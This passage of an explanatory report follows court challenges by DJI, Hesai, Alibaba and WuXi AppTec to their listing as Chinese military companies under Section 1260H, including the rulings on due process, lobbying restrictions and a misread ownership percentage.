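DJI had also claimed a right to advance notice, but on appeal it argued only that the stigma had broadly prevented it from pursuing its trade. It said it had lost two major customers and that several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. This evidence fell far short of showing that DJI had been shut out of its trade. By its own account, DJI was still the market leader after years on the list, and Garcia cited testimony that it held 90 percent of the global consumer market. A dairy company that met this standard in an earlier case had sold almost everything it made to the government, and an official finding that it "lacked integrity" had effectively put it out of business.

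DJI could also have made the argument that won Hesai's case. It mentioned in its brief that it could not contract with the Defense Department but did not argue that this exclusion satisfied the test, so the panel treated the point as forfeited. DJI had apparently dropped the point in the trial court too, where Friedman said the exclusion was too hypothetical to support a claim because DJI had not said it intended to bid for such contracts. The Hesai panel rejected much the same reasoning. The two companies got different results because they made different arguments, and DJI could presumably use Hesai's against a later listing.

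### The cases after August 2026

Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026) reports that the company expects to "set the record straight" in the next stage. DJI remains on the list for now (Tom's Hardware, *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*). Abravanel's *Pentagon Faces Court Again Over Classified Evidence* (September 2026) describes a federal judge's ruling in DJI's favor, but this may be a loose account of the August appeal decision. Hesai's case goes back through the trial court to the Pentagon. The company plans to present its facts and position in the new process, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026).

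DJI might stay on the list even if it wins completely before Friedman, because his case concerns the January 2025 listing and the department gave new reasons in June 2026. The panel did not decide whether the newer listing could later make the old dispute moot. Hesai's right to reply covers only unclassified material. If the department classified its whole explanation of how a company contributes, as it did with DJI, the company could receive everything it was entitled to and still not know what it had to rebut.

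## 2025 and 2026: Tencent, Alibaba and WuXi AppTec dispute the label

Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat and one of the world's largest video game businesses, has been on the list since January 7, 2025. The Defense Department added the face-recognition company SenseTime and the battery maker CATL in the same update. Tencent called its inclusion "clearly a mistake" and said that it was not a military company or supplier and that the listing would not affect its business. Its Hong Kong shares fell about 7 percent in a day. Tencent said it would ask the department to reconsider and would sue if necessary.

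At that point Tencent had no stated reason to dispute, because the department published no justifications before 2026, according to DLA Piper. The department's justification for listing Tencent, in the June 2026 Federal Register notice, is one sentence: "Tencent is indirectly affiliated with the PLA." The department did not say through whom, and it did not call Tencent a military-civil fusion contributor, though it did call Alibaba and Baidu that.

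Tencent has apparently not sued. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) lists Alibaba, DJI, WuXi AppTec and two subsidiaries of the carmaker BYD as companies that have sued, but does not mention a suit by Tencent. The list also omits Hesai, which did sue, but it would be unlikely to leave out a company of Tencent's size.

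### The list that lasted an hour

On October 7, 2025, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg told the armed services committees of Congress in a letter that several more companies belonged on the list. The department posted a new version on February 13, 2026. The Federal Register took it down about an hour later at the department's request, and the department gave no explanation.

The list that the department finally issued on June 8 was almost the same. The main difference, according to *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military*, a guide from the law firm WilmerHale, was that two large makers of memory chips, CXMT and YMTC, were back after apparently being dropped in February. The June list came a few weeks after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. Diplomacy may have delayed it, but that is a guess.

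The new list has 188 entries. WilmerHale counts 65 additions, of which 17 are companies listed in their own right, including Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and the robot maker Unitree. The other 48 are subsidiaries of groups that were already on the list. One is Cirrus, an American maker of small aircraft owned by AVIC, China's state aircraft company. The department also removed ten entities, without conceding that any of them lacked military ties. WilmerHale says the department removed them because it had determined that they did not operate in the United States.

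Among the AI companies, the entries for Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime are identical except for the name. The department calls each company "indirectly affiliated with SASAC" and a contributor through MIIT. An online retailer, a search engine and a face-recognition company presumably deal with the Chinese state in different ways, but the notice does not explain how. Unitree's entry is slightly more specific. The department calls it "indirectly owned by" SASAC and a contributor through its "Little Giant" title, but does not give the size of the state's stake.

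### Should the list include commercial technology firms?

Supporters of the June list value it mainly as a warning. *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, says the warning is aimed at both Beijing and Wall Street. It quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, who called the listings "a warning to American businesses" as well as to the public and every level of government.

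On this view, the Pentagon should list consumer companies in particular, because any military ties they have are less obvious than a state shipyard's. An American company that rents computing power from Alibaba may not know whether the Chinese military does too, and has little means of finding out.

The notice omits the most serious public allegation against Alibaba. In November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025), the Financial Times reported on a White House national security memo claiming that Alibaba had given the PLA technology support against targets in the United States. The memo did not identify the targets. If the allegation is true, it is a far better reason to list Alibaba than an association with the industry ministry. Yet the department's printed justification claims ties to the PLA for Tencent, WuXi AppTec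 and the router maker TP-Link, but not for Alibaba. The department may have kept the allegation for the classified version of the list, or it may not have trusted the evidence. Under the Chenery rule, its lawyers cannot use the memo to defend the listing unless the department relied on it when it listed Alibaba.

The warning is too broad. Fortune (2026) observed that military-civil fusion could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with a presence in the United States. Identical entries for Tencent, Alibaba and WuXi AppTec do not help an American buyer tell which suppliers are risky.

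The companies and Beijing reject the label. In OPB's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026), Alibaba says it is "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu says there is no basis for listing it. The Chinese Embassy accuses the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and making discriminatory lists. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes the measures China took against 56 American entities two weeks later, on June 22. The law firm thinks they were probably a response.

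Alibaba denies being a military company in the ordinary sense, but the statute's definition is broader. In its complaint, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, the company says it builds products for retail, logistics and business computing, "not weapons, defense, or intelligence". Congress wrote the contributor category for companies that do not make weapons, and the test that Judge Friedman applied to Hesai depends on whether the technology has substantial military uses, as cloud computing and AI plainly do. Alibaba has a better chance of winning by attacking the department's evidence of affiliation.

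### Alibaba's suit and the ban on shared lobbyists

Alibaba and its American subsidiary sued on June 23, 2026, in the federal court in San Jose, California. They argue that the listing violates the Administrative Procedure Act, is unconstitutionally vague, and came without due process, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. Cabili (2026), in *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to fight its way off the Chinese military*, reports that Alibaba says it sent the Defense Department evidence for months, got no reply, and learned of its listing from the Federal Register.

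If that account is right, Alibaba's complaint resembles the one that won Hesai its appeal in August. But the D.C. Circuit's decisions do not bind a court in California, so Judge Eumi Lee, who is hearing Alibaba's case, does not have to follow them.

Alibaba also challenged the rule that keeps Pentagon contractors from sharing lobbyists with listed companies. The rule took effect on June 30, and Alibaba asked for an emergency order against the rule the same day. *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to DoD blacklist* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that by then all of the company's more than two dozen registered lobbyists had withdrawn in a matter of weeks. *Alibaba wins reprieve from US lobbying ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five lobbying firms dropped Alibaba and four dropped Tencent.

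Alibaba argued that the rule in effect barred it from speaking and from hiring a lobbyist. The rule forbids neither, but the company said no established lobbying firm would give up tens of thousands of Pentagon contractors for one client. It said it had lost "its voice across the whole of its dealings with the federal government", in violation of the First Amendment. Moolenaar and another House Republican, Elise Stefanik, had urged the department to enforce the rule strictly so that contractors would avoid lobbyists who also serve companies "executing the military ambitions of the Chinese Communist Party".

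That phrase fits only if the department has listed the right companies. A company listed by mistake needs lobbyists more than most companies do, and the rule takes them away before any court has examined the listing.

The department maintained that the rule was constitutional but agreed to a temporary truce, which Lee approved on July 5. On October 26 she granted a preliminary injunction that bars the government from denying a company Pentagon contracts because the company, its parent or a subsidiary does business with a firm that lobbies for Alibaba.

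The order leaves Alibaba on the list. The court has yet to decide whether to remove the company, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). In the same article, the analyst Chelsey Tam calls the injunction "a symbolic and procedural win" with little financial effect, because Alibaba does little business in the United States. She thinks the listing will continue to deter American investors and partners.

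The injunction protects only Alibaba's lobbyists. Baptista and Chen report that two BYD subsidiaries filed their own First Amendment suit against the same rule in September.

### WuXi AppTec and the 5.32 percent

WuXi AppTec develops, tests and manufactures drugs for other companies. It has more than 1,000 American customers, who provided about 70 percent of its revenue in 2025. On August 7, 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the company's listing after checking the Pentagon's claims against the sources it cited.

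WuXi AppTec had tried to stay off the list. It briefed department officials in August 2024 and did not appear on the January 2025 list. It met with them again in November 2025, unaware that Feinberg had already told Congress the company should be listed. On June 8, 2026, it wrote to Feinberg to dispute the one-sentence justification that the department had posted and withdrawn in February. Hours later the department published the same sentence again, claiming that SASAC indirectly owned WuXi and that WuXi was indirectly affiliated with SASTIND and the PLA.

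WuXi sued on June 11. It saw the internal report behind that sentence only through the lawsuit. The report contained evidence for each of the three claims. The department said any one of them was enough, so WuXi had to show that all three were probably unsound.

The ownership claim depended on a misread percentage. AVIC, which SASAC owns, runs an investment fund whose name includes the words "Military-Civilian Integration". The department said in its report that this fund held 5.32 percent of WuXi. It cited a 2019 web post that listed WuXi among the fund's top holdings at 5.32 percent, and a 2024 post that explained the figure as a share of "the fund's net asset value". The fund had put 5.32 percent of its own money into WuXi shares, which does not show how much of WuXi it owned.

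WuXi calculated that a 5.32 percent stake in the company would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times everything the fund owned at the end of that year. The fund had in fact bought about $200,000 of shares on the open market, or roughly 0.001 percent of the company. Boasberg did not adopt these figures because they came from outside the administrative record. He did not need them, since the department's own two sources contradicted its claim.

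Government lawyers replied that a court must accept an agency's reading of the evidence even when another reading is also plausible. Boasberg agreed with the rule but said it did not apply because the department had misstated its evidence. He called its conclusion "flat-out wrong". He left open whether the fund's actual holding could count as indirect ownership. That would be very hard to argue under Friedman's reading in the DJI case, which was that ownership requires some control.

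### Who ran the studies

The department based its other two claims on a table, published by China's science ministry, of approvals issued in October 2022 for drug studies that used human genetic material. The department's report said that WuXi had "received approval" for five sets of studies, which it conducted with universities that SASTIND supervises. The department's only evidence for its claim that WuXi was affiliated with the PLA was a sixth study, at the PLA General Hospital.

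The table has separate columns for the applicant, the hospital, the contract research organization and the outside laboratory. WuXi and its subsidiaries appear only in the laboratory column. The applicants, which received the approvals, were mostly international drug companies. For the study at the PLA hospital, the applicant was Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes drugs, and WuXi's subsidiary was one of three laboratories. The table does not show that WuXi had any dealings with the universities or hospitals, and WuXi's chief executive swore that in such studies the company contracts only with the applicant.

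Another row in the table listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University, one of the universities the department had cited against WuXi. As the applicant, Michigan had a closer connection to the study than a laboratory would. Boasberg wrote that if processing samples made WuXi an affiliate of SASTIND, the same logic "would make a member of the Big Ten a Chinese military company", referring to Michigan's college sports league.

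He left open the possibility that laboratory work could amount to affiliation if the department described the work correctly and explained why the relationship was close. This makes the decision less of a break with the Hesai and DJI rulings than it may seem. Friedman had let the department draw generous inferences from thin sources. Boasberg also said he owed the department great deference, but it had got the contents of its sources wrong before drawing any inference from them.

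Boasberg also doubted that "indirect affiliation" is a ground for listing at all. His decision did not depend on this point, but it could matter more to other companies. The statute covers companies "directly or indirectly owned by, controlled by, or beneficially owned by" a state body and, separately, companies "affiliated with" one. He thought "indirectly" most naturally applied only to ownership and control. The word may also be redundant, because Congress had already defined affiliation to include informal association.

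If another judge adopted this reading, the department would lose its only published reason for listing Tencent, unless it could show that the association was close enough to count without the word "indirectly". Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime would benefit less, because the department also calls each of them a contributor for being affiliated with MIIT, and that part of their entries does not use the word "indirectly".

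### The harm to WuXi

WuXi also had to show that it could not wait for a final judgment. Within weeks of the listing, several American customers had paused projects, and two had ended or moved work, saying they needed to protect their government funding. One longstanding customer stopped using WuXi altogether. A supplier suspended shipments, and an online marketplace for research services blocked purchases from WuXi unless the buyer had a special exception.

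The department first argued that the harm was speculative because the White House budget office had not yet put WuXi on its BIOSECURE Act list. Boasberg replied that customers were already leaving. The department also said that losses in the millions of dollars were small for a company with annual revenue of $6.7 billion. Boasberg thought the first weeks' losses were a minimum, since they were still growing and the listing affected every part of the business. Finally, the department pointed out that some customers had said only that they would wait and see, so they might return once WuXi was off the list.

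The third answer was the best of the three, but it fits the drug industry badly. A customer that moves a drug to another manufacturer may have to revalidate the production process, transfer the testing methods and file new submissions with the Food and Drug Administration. It is unlikely to pay for all that again to come back. A company that sells ordinary goods, or one with as little American business as Alibaba, would find it harder to show this kind of harm.

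Boasberg found that national security concerns did not outweigh the case for an injunction. He accepted that the government has a strong interest in keeping hostile influence out of its supply chains, but Congress had also required a published justification for every company, and he reasoned that the public has an interest in the list being accurate. The department had not claimed to hold any classified evidence against WuXi. He refused to pause the injunction for an appeal and set WuXi's security bond at one dollar.

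The injunction lasts only while the case proceeds, and it does not stop the department from listing WuXi again. Boasberg did not find that the company was harmless, and his opinion indicates that a new listing would need an accurate account of the evidence and an explanation of how that evidence meets the statute. The first BIOSECURE Act list is due by December 18. Boasberg treated a Section 1260H listing as a precondition for that list, which would keep WuXi off it unless the department lists the company again or gets the injunction lifted. WilmerHale reads the act as also covering some companies without a Section 1260H listing, so WuXi could still be named even if the department does nothing.
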